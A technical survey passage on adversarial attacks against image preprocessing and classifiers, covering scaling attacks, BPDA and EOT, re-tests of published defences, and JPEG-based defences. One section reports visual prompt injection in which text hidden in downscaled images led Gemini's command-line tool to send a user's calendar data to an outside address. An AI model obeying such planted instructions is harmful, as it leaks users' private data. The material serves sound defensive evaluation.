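Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the final label. Existing attacks for this setting try random noise, observe when the label flips, and use that to estimate which direction to move in. Gao and colleagues draw the noise at the size of the small image and map it back through the scaler to the large one, so that it falls mainly on the pixels that the scaler reads.

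Suppose a perturbation of L2 length ℓ fools the classifier at 224 × 224. If the scaler reads one pixel per block, the attacker can put each change on that pixel, and the large image's perturbation also has length ℓ. Gao and colleagues divide lengths by β to compare images of different sizes, which gives ℓ/β, so the expected gain is a factor of β. With area scaling, the smallest perturbation that shifts a block's average by a given amount changes all β² pixels equally. The total length is then β·ℓ, or ℓ after the division, so the attacker gains nothing.

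Their measurements fit this closely. On photographs of faces, with 10,000 queries per image, the median perturbation was 5.26 against the classifier alone, 1.73 with a shrink factor of 3 (3.0 times smaller) and 1.03 with a factor of 5 (5.1 times smaller). The scaler was OpenCV's bilinear method, which reads a single pixel per block at odd factors.

The median filter initially slowed the attack. If a search keeps raising one pixel, the median soon stops changing, so the attacker learns nothing from most queries. Gao and colleagues solved this with a form of BPDA that smoothly approximates the median with a weighted average of the window's middle values. The table gives results for one of their attacks, HopSkipJump, after 20,000 queries. An attack succeeds if it fools the system with a scaled L2 perturbation of at most 1.0.

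| System attacked | Median perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.94 | 53% |
| With scaler, noise not fitted to it | 0.82 | 60% |
| With scaler, noise fitted to it | 0.28 | 90% |
| With scaler and median filter, no stand-in | 2.31 | 34% |
| With scaler and median filter, stand-in used | 0.68 | 67% |

The median filter therefore removes much of the attacker's advantage, but attacking the filtered system still takes less effort than attacking the classifier directly.

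This weakens the claim that median reconstruction stops every variant of the attack, but not the narrower claim, which Gao and colleagues accept, that the filter keeps an attacker from hiding a whole unrelated picture.

Gao and colleagues' results also weaken the claims for three detectors from *Decamouflage* (2020). The first shrinks and re-enlarges the image and measures the difference from the original, the second applies a minimum filter and measures the difference, and the third looks for extra peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. All three were built to find a hidden picture, and Gao's small perturbations got past them without any special adjustment.

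The random filter, area scaling and Pillow's bilinear scaling kept attackers from exploiting the scaler, even when they had full access to the system. The random filter works because a random pick from a window equals the window's mean on average, so an attacker who averages over the draws (EOT) faces the equivalent of area scaling. These defences only remove the advantage that a vulnerable scaler gives the attacker, so the classifier is still as easy to fool as it would be without a scaler.

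Gao and colleagues also tested Tencent's service, at least a year and a half after Xiao and colleagues published. With 3,000 queries per image and a larger perturbation budget of 2.0, the ordinary attack succeeded on 21.8% of images and the scaler-aware attack on 51.7%. The gap suggests that Tencent's scaler still ignored many pixels.

### Hidden text in multimodal assistants

Newer models can read text in pictures, and an assistant may treat that text as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in outside material to redirect a model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated the attack with pictures whose text became legible only after downscaling. It worked against Google Gemini's web interface, developer interface and command-line tool, as well as Vertex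 AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The theft also depended on a setting that let the assistant use a connected service, Zapier, without asking for confirmation. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in its default secure configuration, because users had to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for the Zapier connection. Both may be right, since the unsafe default seems to have come with the connector. As summarised, Google's reply covers what the assistant may do with a hidden instruction but not whether the instruction can reach the model.

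Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact picture the model receives, and requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It advises against relying on a less vulnerable scaling method. A later conference talk by the firm, listed in Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the work to audio transformations and other preprocessing steps.

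### Changes that area scaling does not stop

A later attack hides text without relying on skipped pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with lettering built into the texture. Shrinking the image averages away the fine texture and leaves the coarse letters. Area scaling has the same effect, so it doesn't protect against this attack.

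An attack counted as successful if a model's description of the 512 × 512 picture did not reveal the text but its description of a 64 × 64 version did. The success rate averaged 58.75% across four commercial models. In a separate test of defences on another model, the rate was 68% with no defence and between 67% and 69% with area scaling, a median filter, JPEG compression or blurring.

This attack has limited practical reach. Its success rate fell to 17.68% when the small version was 128 × 128 and to 6.85% at 224 × 224. When two web-browsing agents processed these pictures, they took a relevant harmful action in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for the baseline pictures.

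Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, which compares the text a model finds in the 512 × 512 picture with the text it finds in nine smaller versions. It rejects the picture if new text appears consistently in the smaller versions. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean pictures.

The rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0% against an attacker who had retrained on pictures that evaded ScaleGuard. This is weak evidence of robustness. The attacker retrained for only one round, on eight pictures, and did worse than the attacker who did not know the defence, both with and without the detector. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, although the two were tested on different pictures.

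The reverse attack, making visible content disappear, also works against area scaling, because changes that keep a block's average the same don't alter the scaled-down image. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build pairs of pictures that require opposite answers to the same question but are bit-for-bit identical after preprocessing. Of 20 preprocessing configurations for vision-language models, 17 allowed such pairs. The paper proves that its construction cannot produce any for the other three.

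No change to the model can separate such a pair, because scaling removes the difference before the images reach it. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the scaled-down image, which would expose missing detail as well as hidden text. This doesn't help when an agent browses the web unattended, because nobody is there to look.

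## Optimising through the filter: the re-tests of published image defences

Gao and colleagues had to approximate the median with a smooth function because the real median gave their search too little gradient information. Many image filters cause the same difficulty. Some round pixel values, so a small change in the input often leaves the output unchanged. Others behave differently each time they run. PGD then gets zero or misleading gradients and can fail even though adversarial examples exist. This problem, called gradient masking, has made many weak defences look strong.

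Four re-tests of published defences, from 2017 to 2020, showed that the designers' own attacks had often been too weak. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four, so they are not fully independent, but the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test confirmed its results.

### Rounding and BPDA

A filter that reduces bit depth to two bits per colour value rounds each value between 0 and 255 to the nearest of 0, 85, 170 and 255. A pixel at 120 becomes 85, and so does a pixel at 119 or 121, so the filter's slope at 120 is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the model's gradient multiplied by this slope. That gradient is therefore also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

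Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such filters. The attacker runs the real filter forwards, but replaces its slope with that of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each round of the attack then has three steps:

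1. Filter the current image x_t to get z_t = g(x_t).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at z_t, as if z_t were the input.
3. Apply the step to the unfiltered image and clip it to the budget: x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_z L(f(z_t), y)) ).

Suppose the loss rises when a pixel at 120 gets brighter, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The first three steps take the pixel to 122, 124 and 126, and the filter still outputs 85. The fourth step takes it to 128, which the filter rounds to 170, so a change of 8 in the image changes the model's input by 85. A pixel that starts at 100 can only reach 108, which the filter still rounds to 85, so the model's input stays the same.

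If pixel values are spread evenly, raising every pixel by 8 takes about 9.4% of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 85. The average change is 0.094 × 85, or about 8, the same as without the filter. The identity works as a stand-in for the filter because it gets this average right, even though it is wrong for almost every individual pixel.

BPDA uses the stand-in only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was no longer attacking the real filter. BPDA also tends to need more rounds than ordinary PGD because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

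For other filters, attackers need a closer approximation than the identity function. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. For JPEG, attackers can write a differentiable version of the compressor. On neural speech codecs, the identity function can fail altogether.

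### Random filters and EOT

With a random filter, the gradient for one draw may favour a perturbation that works only for that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over the filter's whole distribution T:

maximise E_(t∼T) [ L(f(t(x+δ)), y) ].

The attacker cannot usually compute this average exactly, so at every step they draw k versions of the filter, compute a gradient for each and follow the mean:

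(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x+δ)), y).

Averaging the gradient over k draws preserves the part common to all of them and shrinks the part specific to each draw by a factor of about √k, so 40 draws reduce it to roughly a sixth. If the filter is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate the filter's gradient in each draw.

An attacker can defeat Xie and colleagues' 2018 resize-and-pad defence by sampling only a small part of its random distribution. The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at random within a black border to reach 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew patterns at random and reduced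 accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten.

A third kind of filter runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in. The chain rule then multiplies so many slopes that the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only among inputs that the filter leaves unchanged, so they don't have to differentiate through the filter.

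### Ten detectors, 2017

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors of adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which re-expresses an image as a weighted sum of standard patterns), two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the input or added randomness. They attacked each detector with no knowledge of it and, where that failed, with full knowledge. They also tried some attacks knowing how the designers had trained the detector but not its parameters.

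Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the oblivious attack, because the designers had tested them on weaker attacks. One detector that examined the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

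One of the detectors based on principal components worked on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, while ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole image, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

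Another detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off each time and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack. They traced the failure to their loss function, because the detector's score could vary by several orders of magnitude and no single weight balanced it against the size of the perturbation. A second attack with a different loss function defeated the detector, which would otherwise have passed an adaptive test.

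A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), lists the lessons they drew. Randomness can force the attacker to make larger changes, but defences that work directly on pixel values are ineffective. Designers should also test on more than MNIST.

### Feature squeezing and combinations of weak defences, 2017

Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, uses two filters to detect adversarial images. One reduces bit depth, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original image and both filtered versions, compares the three sets of class probabilities, and rejects the image if any two differ by more than a threshold. In the designers' tests against two standard attacks, the detector was right 99.74% of the time.

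He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences can be combined into a strong one. For feature squeezing, they took 100 random test images from each of two datasets, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and searched for the smallest successful perturbation.

They included the median filter in the model they attacked. For the rounding filter, they searched using the network without rounding, checked whether each intermediate image fooled the classifier once rounded, and repeated this from many random starting points. Against the joint detector, they used gradients from the original and median-filtered versions and kept only images that stayed below its detection threshold. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The figures are average L2 perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

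| System attacked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding to one bit makes MNIST harder to attack because the digits are almost pure black and white. A black pixel has to cross half the brightness range before its rounded value changes. Rounding to three bits or more made almost no difference on MNIST. Larger median filters helped the attacker. With a 5 × 5 window, a perturbation of 0.61 was enough, less than half of what the unfiltered classifier required, probably because a window that wide erases parts of the pen strokes.

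In the CIFAR-10 column, the attack on the joint detector needed a smaller perturbation than the attack on rounding alone. This is odd because an image that beats the joint detector must get nearly the same probabilities with and without rounding, so it should almost always beat the rounding filter too. The search against rounding must have missed better solutions, so 0.945 overstates the filter's strength. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also looked less suspicious than the originals, with an average detector score of 0.168 against 0.225.

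He and colleagues then combined three unrelated detectors. On CIFAR-10, evading all three at once raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Attacks computed against one detector also fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time, which may explain why the combination added so little protection.

An attacker may not need to know about feature squeezing to get past it. Sharma and Chen (*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, 2018) evaded the joint detector on both datasets just by running standard attacks at higher strength.

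### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

By 2018 more designers were claiming that their defences held against an attacker with full access. Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that made this claim without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen.

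One of the nine papers proposed five input filters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The best filter had kept more than 60% accuracy in the designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues used EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity for bit depth and JPEG, and both techniques for the other two. Accuracy fell to zero, and the attacker could make the classifier output any label they liked.

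The new attack cut the accuracy of a model defended by thermometer encoding from 50% to 0%. The encoding's designers had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model on examples from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

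### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests, 2020

These results changed how new defences were tested. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every one they had selected. They defeated these defences with existing techniques.

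Three of the thirteen defences alter the image before classification. The first keeps only the strongest frequencies of each image, to remove L0 perturbations. Its designers had attacked only the unfiltered model. The filter was differentiable, so an ordinary attack could be run through it, and this succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

The second, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA but had not averaged over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack, accuracy stayed at 35%. Averaging each step over 40 random masks reduced it to 15%. To find out why it went no lower, they removed the filter and attacked the classifier alone, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier a little more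 robust, and the filter added almost nothing beyond that.

The third, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other images and averages the model's outputs. To test it, the designers ran several attacks, each of which failed, and averaged the finished perturbations. Attacking with gradients averaged at each step reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the filter.

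Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise starting with plain gradient descent on the whole system and adding complications only when that fails, because a simple attack is easier to debug. They also recommend a consistent loss, one that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.

One detector has a separate checker for each class and rejects an image if the checker for the predicted class gives a low score. Its designers tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' checkers. This could fail because the two steps could target different classes. If the classifier predicted "cat" and the "truck" checker scored highest, the attack raised the "truck" score and the system still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, pushing the classifier towards it and then raising that class's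 score, and kept the best result. This lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images.

EOT also fails if the attacker optimises the wrong loss. Another detector adds noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. Ordinary PGD makes the model abnormally confident, which the detector can spot, and averaging over the noise doesn't fix this. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to match the model's scores to those for a real image of another class. This reduced the detection rate from a reported 71.4% to zero.

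They warn against reusing these attacks as templates, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also say BPDA suits only functions that are already nearly differentiable.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack does better than PGD.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
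- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Some designers had published such results without noticing the problem. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack but 67% under adversarial examples made for another model. An ensemble in the 2020 re-test still had nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Its code computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which corrupted the gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from 57% to under 5%.

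The 2020 re-test shows two more warning signs. The first is that a defence scores about the same under oblivious and adaptive attacks, as Mixup Inference did, like the *R-SNN* event filter. The second is that an attack may have stopped too early. One defence's score fell from 48% to 10% when Tramèr and colleagues took larger steps and ran PGD for 250 rounds, and a different attack then reduced it to zero.

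Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. They also advise against capping the attacker's computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Filter tests in 2026

In *GateDrain*, the small model offloaded at least 99.8% of attacked images to the cloud under all twelve filter settings once the attack included the filter. Gu and colleagues tested three qualities of JPEG, three bit depths, three levels of Gaussian noise, a 3 × 3 median, random resizing and padding, and a filter that combines bit-depth reduction with a median. They used the identity for the non-differentiable filters and averaged over eight draws per step for the random ones. Some filters also lowered the small model's confidence on clean images, which raised normal offloading by up to 7.5 points.

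The test does not show whether the filters made the attack any harder. The budget was 8/255, but without a filter PGD achieved almost complete offloading at 0.5/255. A filter could have forced the attacker to use a perturbation several times larger, and the result would have looked the same. Repeating the adaptive attacks at smaller budgets would show whether the filters made a difference.

DefQ rounds the input to a network that can stop early on easy images, and its designers suggested that such defences would survive adaptive attacks. Gu and colleagues say their result challenges this conjecture, but their evidence is indirect because they tested rounding in their own system, not in DefQ.

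Other recent work still tests filters only against oblivious attacks. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attack models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. Without a filter, they made the click miss its target in 75.07% of cases on one model and 72.93% on another. With fixed JPEG compression or blurring, the rate fell to between 13.09% and 20.92%. The attacker in this test has full access to the model but ignores the filter. Ran and Zhao label the test "non-adaptive" and leave adaptive defences to future work. The attack already uses PGD, so including the blur, or JPEG with an identity gradient, would take little work, and the earlier re-tests suggest that much of the protection would disappear.

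### When an adaptive attack fails

A filter may survive an adaptive attack because the filter is strong or because the attack is weak, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised detector was. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Adversarial training best supports the defender's reading. Athalye and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues and could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks for masked gradients, and gradient attacks succeeded on some images, so the model's gradients were evidently usable.

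When their attack on the class-by-class detector stopped at 11%, Tramèr and colleagues thought a much lower figure was unlikely. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and their attack was also simple, which left little room for mistakes. Doubling the number of PGD rounds and restarting from ten random points gained only about one more percentage point.

Defense-GAN is the one 2018 defence that Athalye and colleagues defeated only partly. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples that the network could produce, which a perfect version of the filter would leave unchanged. The real filter's search for the closest image is imperfect, so it altered some of them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining robustness seems to come from errors in the filter's search, and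 an attacker with a better method might be able to predict those errors.

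## JPEG compression: moving the perturbation to frequencies that survive

JPEG compression is one of the most common filters in the re-tests described so far. Almost every device already has the software, and JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice, which designers expected to include imperceptible perturbations. But the table that determines what JPEG discards is public, so an attacker can look up which changes will survive.

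### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first converts the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and halves the resolution of the colour channels in each direction. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. The first coefficient represents the block's average, the next few represent slow gradients, and the last represents a pattern almost as fine as a checkerboard.

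Most of the loss happens in the next step, quantisation. JPEG divides each coefficient C by an entry Q from a fixed table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies it by Q again:

C′ = Q · round(C/Q).

At quality 50, the standard brightness table has entries between 10 and 16 for the lowest frequencies and around 100 for the highest. At other quality settings q, the software multiplies the table by 50/q if q is below 50 and by 2 − q/50 otherwise. The entries are therefore half as large at quality 75 and twice as large at quality 25.

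Suppose an attacker adds 12 to two coefficients in one block. Neither change moves any pixel by more than 3 of its 255 steps.

| | Low frequency | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Table entry Q | 11 | 99 |
| Clean coefficient | 40 | 3 |
| Clean coefficient after JPEG | 4 × 11 = 44 | 0 × 99 = 0 |
| Attacked coefficient | 52 | 15 |
| Attacked coefficient after JPEG | 5 × 11 = 55 | 0 × 99 = 0 |

JPEG passes on 11 of the 12 units at the low frequency and none at the high one.

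The distribution of coefficient values matters as well as the size of the table entries. High-frequency coefficients are close to zero in most photographs, so an attacker has to add almost 50 before the rounded value changes. Low-frequency coefficients vary widely from block to block, so some always lie near a rounding boundary and a small change pushes them across it. On average the change survives, as it does with bit-depth reduction.

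### Early results against attackers who ignored the filter

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested JPEG at quality 75 on an ImageNet classifier. A one-step attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the average probability of the classifier's original answer from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and JPEG raised it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, JPEG hardly helped. The researchers also shuffled the changes that JPEG made to each image among its pixels and added them to the attacked image. This did not help at all, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes.

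Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues also retrained the classifier on compressed images so that it would tolerate the blocky artefacts (*Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, 2017). They called this "vaccination" and tested it on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Their larger system (*SHIELD*, 2018) compresses each 8 × 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and four retrained models then vote on the answer. They tested this system on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker in the table knew the original model completely but did not know about the filter or the retraining.

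| Attack | No filter | JPEG, quality 100 | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 10.3% | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 9.8% | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| Iterated gradient sign, 4/255 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| One-step gradient sign, 4/255 | 18.4% | 44.0% | 59.3% |

JPEG at quality 100 hardly compresses an image, yet it undid nearly all the damage from the two L2 attacks. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, which leaves the image just over the classifier's boundary, so almost any disturbance moves it back. A 3 × 3 median filter restored accuracy to 70.4%. The high scores in these two rows are therefore weak evidence for JPEG in particular. SHIELD outperforms light compression only against the two stronger attacks.

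Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets and has no 8 × 8 blocks. At the strongest compression their tools allowed, accuracy against an iterated attack at 15/255 was 51.1% with JPEG2000, 22.9% with JPEG and 1.6% without compression. However, the JPEG2000 files were about half the size, so JPEG2000 had discarded more. When they matched the formats by distortion, the best scores against this attack were nearly equal, at 46.1% and 45.2%. They did not report accuracy on clean images compressed this heavily.

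### A quantisation table designed for defence

In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the DCT coefficients of one-step perturbations and found them spread across all 64 frequencies. The standard JPEG quantization table is poorly suited to removing such a perturbation, because it quantizes low frequencies finely to preserve the picture's appearance.

Liu and colleagues therefore designed a new quantisation table to remove the perturbation. If no pixel can change by more than ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. A quantisation step larger than 16ε will then round the perturbation away, provided that the clean coefficient is already a multiple of the step. To meet this condition, they compress the picture twice, once in the camera before an attacker can alter it and again before classification.

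The filter used a quantization step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most in natural images and 30 for the rest. Against six attacks that ignored the filter, average accuracy was 91% with both passes, 56% with only the second, and 21% with ordinary JPEG at quality 90.

Under their rule, a quantization step of 30 is guaranteed to remove the perturbation only for budgets below about 2/255, and the common budget of 8/255 would require steps above 128. The first compression pass also gives no protection if the attacker supplies the picture, for example by uploading it to a website.

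Liu and colleagues tested the single-pass version against BPDA as well. Accuracy under attack was 10% with the original quantization steps. Tripling the steps raised it to 60% but lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 74%. BPDA usually approximates the filter as the identity function when computing gradients, and this approximation becomes less accurate as the steps grow, so part of that 60% may come from a weak attack.

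### Optimising through a differentiable JPEG

A closer stand-in already existed. In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, pointed out that rounding is the only step in JPEG without a usable gradient. They replaced round(x) with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

This approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is 3(x − round(x))², which is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers. In the worked example, the high-frequency coefficient divided by its table entry is 0.03, where the slope is about 0.003. For the low-frequency coefficient, the result is 3.64, where the slope is about 0.4. The gradient is therefore weighted towards the low-frequency coefficient by a factor of more than 100.

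Shin and Song ran an iterative attack with a budget of 3/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at each JPEG quality the defender might use.

| Attack fitted to | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| No JPEG | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
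| All four settings | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

The attack fitted to quality 50 almost always worked at that quality, but at quality 25 it did no better than an attack that ignored JPEG. This is probably because JPEG rounds each frequency coefficient to a multiple of a step that depends on the quality. At quality 50, with a step of 11, a coefficient of 38 rounds to 33 and one of 39 rounds to 44, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 11. At quality 25 the step is 22 and both round to 44, so the change disappears. An attacker who knows the exact quality can exploit many of these rounding boundaries, but they move when the quality changes.

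Averaging the gradient over several qualities, a form of EOT, favours changes that work at all of them. Shin and Song averaged over the four settings in the table and gave more weight to those where the attack was doing worst. This made the attack slightly weaker at quality 50 but much stronger at quality 25. In a harder test, where the attack had to make the classifier output a chosen class within a budget of 7/255, averaging raised the success rate at quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%. They tested only the qualities they had averaged over, so it is unclear how well the attack works at others.

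The same method defeated SHIELD, which compresses each block of a picture at a quality chosen at random from four. A 299 × 299 picture has about 1,400 blocks, so an attacker cannot try every combination. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), who included several of SHIELD's designers, needed only four versions of each picture. They compressed the whole picture at each of the four qualities with Shin and Song's approximation, then averaged the outputs of all four models on all four versions.

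With PGD at 16/255, SHIELD's accuracy fell to 1.7%. In 64.3% of cases it output the attacker's target class, the one it had originally given the lowest probability. Training the four models from scratch, instead of adapting them from one parent model, lowered that rate to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%. An attacker who knew the filter but had to train substitute models reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 21.4% and never got SHIELD to output the target class.

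Cornelius and colleagues also found a flaw in the original tests. SHIELD's code cropped each picture to its centre before classifying it, but the attacks were designed without accounting for this. The cropping produced a significant part of the reported robustness, so the SHIELD scores in the earlier table reflect both cropping and compression.

### Searching only the low frequencies

An attacker can also restrict the perturbation to frequencies that most filters preserve, which avoids the need to model JPEG. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) does this with a black-box method called the boundary attack. The attack starts from random noise that the system misclassifies and moves towards the real photograph in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified.

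Guo and colleagues drew these random steps from the lowest frequencies of the whole picture's DCT. Keeping the lowest eighth in each direction leaves 2,352 dimensions to search, 1/64 of the full number. The shortest remaining wave is about 16 pixels long, so it completes only half a cycle within a JPEG block. Most of it therefore falls on the block's four lowest coefficients, whose quantization table entries at quality 50 are 11, 12, 12 and 16.

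Without a filter, the restricted attack needed a median of 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the original. With JPEG at quality 75, the original attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the restricted attack reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, or a typical change of 8/255 per pixel value. The restricted attack also got past rounding to three bits, and it used no knowledge of the filter in either case.

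Restricting an attack to low frequencies makes its perturbations larger. In a white-box test, an attack limited to the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction still succeeded on every picture, but its squared error was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. When limited to the lowest thirty-second, it succeeded on only 56% of pictures. Newer black-box attacks still use the technique. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), for example, draws its noise from the lowest quarter in each direction, or 6.25% of all frequency components.

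A smaller search space might have explained the whole benefit, whichever frequencies remained. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by restricting an attack to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They attacked an adversarially trained model behind each of the four best filters from a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric changes, and a median filter. (None used JPEG.)

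The low-frequency version always did best of the four. The researchers computed these perturbations without the filters, yet the attack succeeded just as often with the winning denoiser as without it.

The unrestricted attack did better than the low-frequency one when the model had no defence. It also did better on the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, where restricting the attack to the lowest 4 × 4 frequencies cut its success rate from 54.6% to 26.5%. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet pictures but not the unrestricted ones. The low-frequency attack gets through the filter partly by making a more visible change, and an L∞ budget does not measure visibility.

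### Are adversarial perturbations naturally high-frequency?

At least for one-step attacks, measurements by Liu and colleagues contradict the claim that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. The case for JPEG as a defence rested on this claim, which Das and colleagues gave as a reason for SHIELD's success.

A perturbation can also look high-frequency when its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. A JPEG block has 64 coefficients, and only 6 of them are low-frequency if that means the average and the five slowest-varying patterns. The other 58 therefore hold about 91% of the perturbation's energy.

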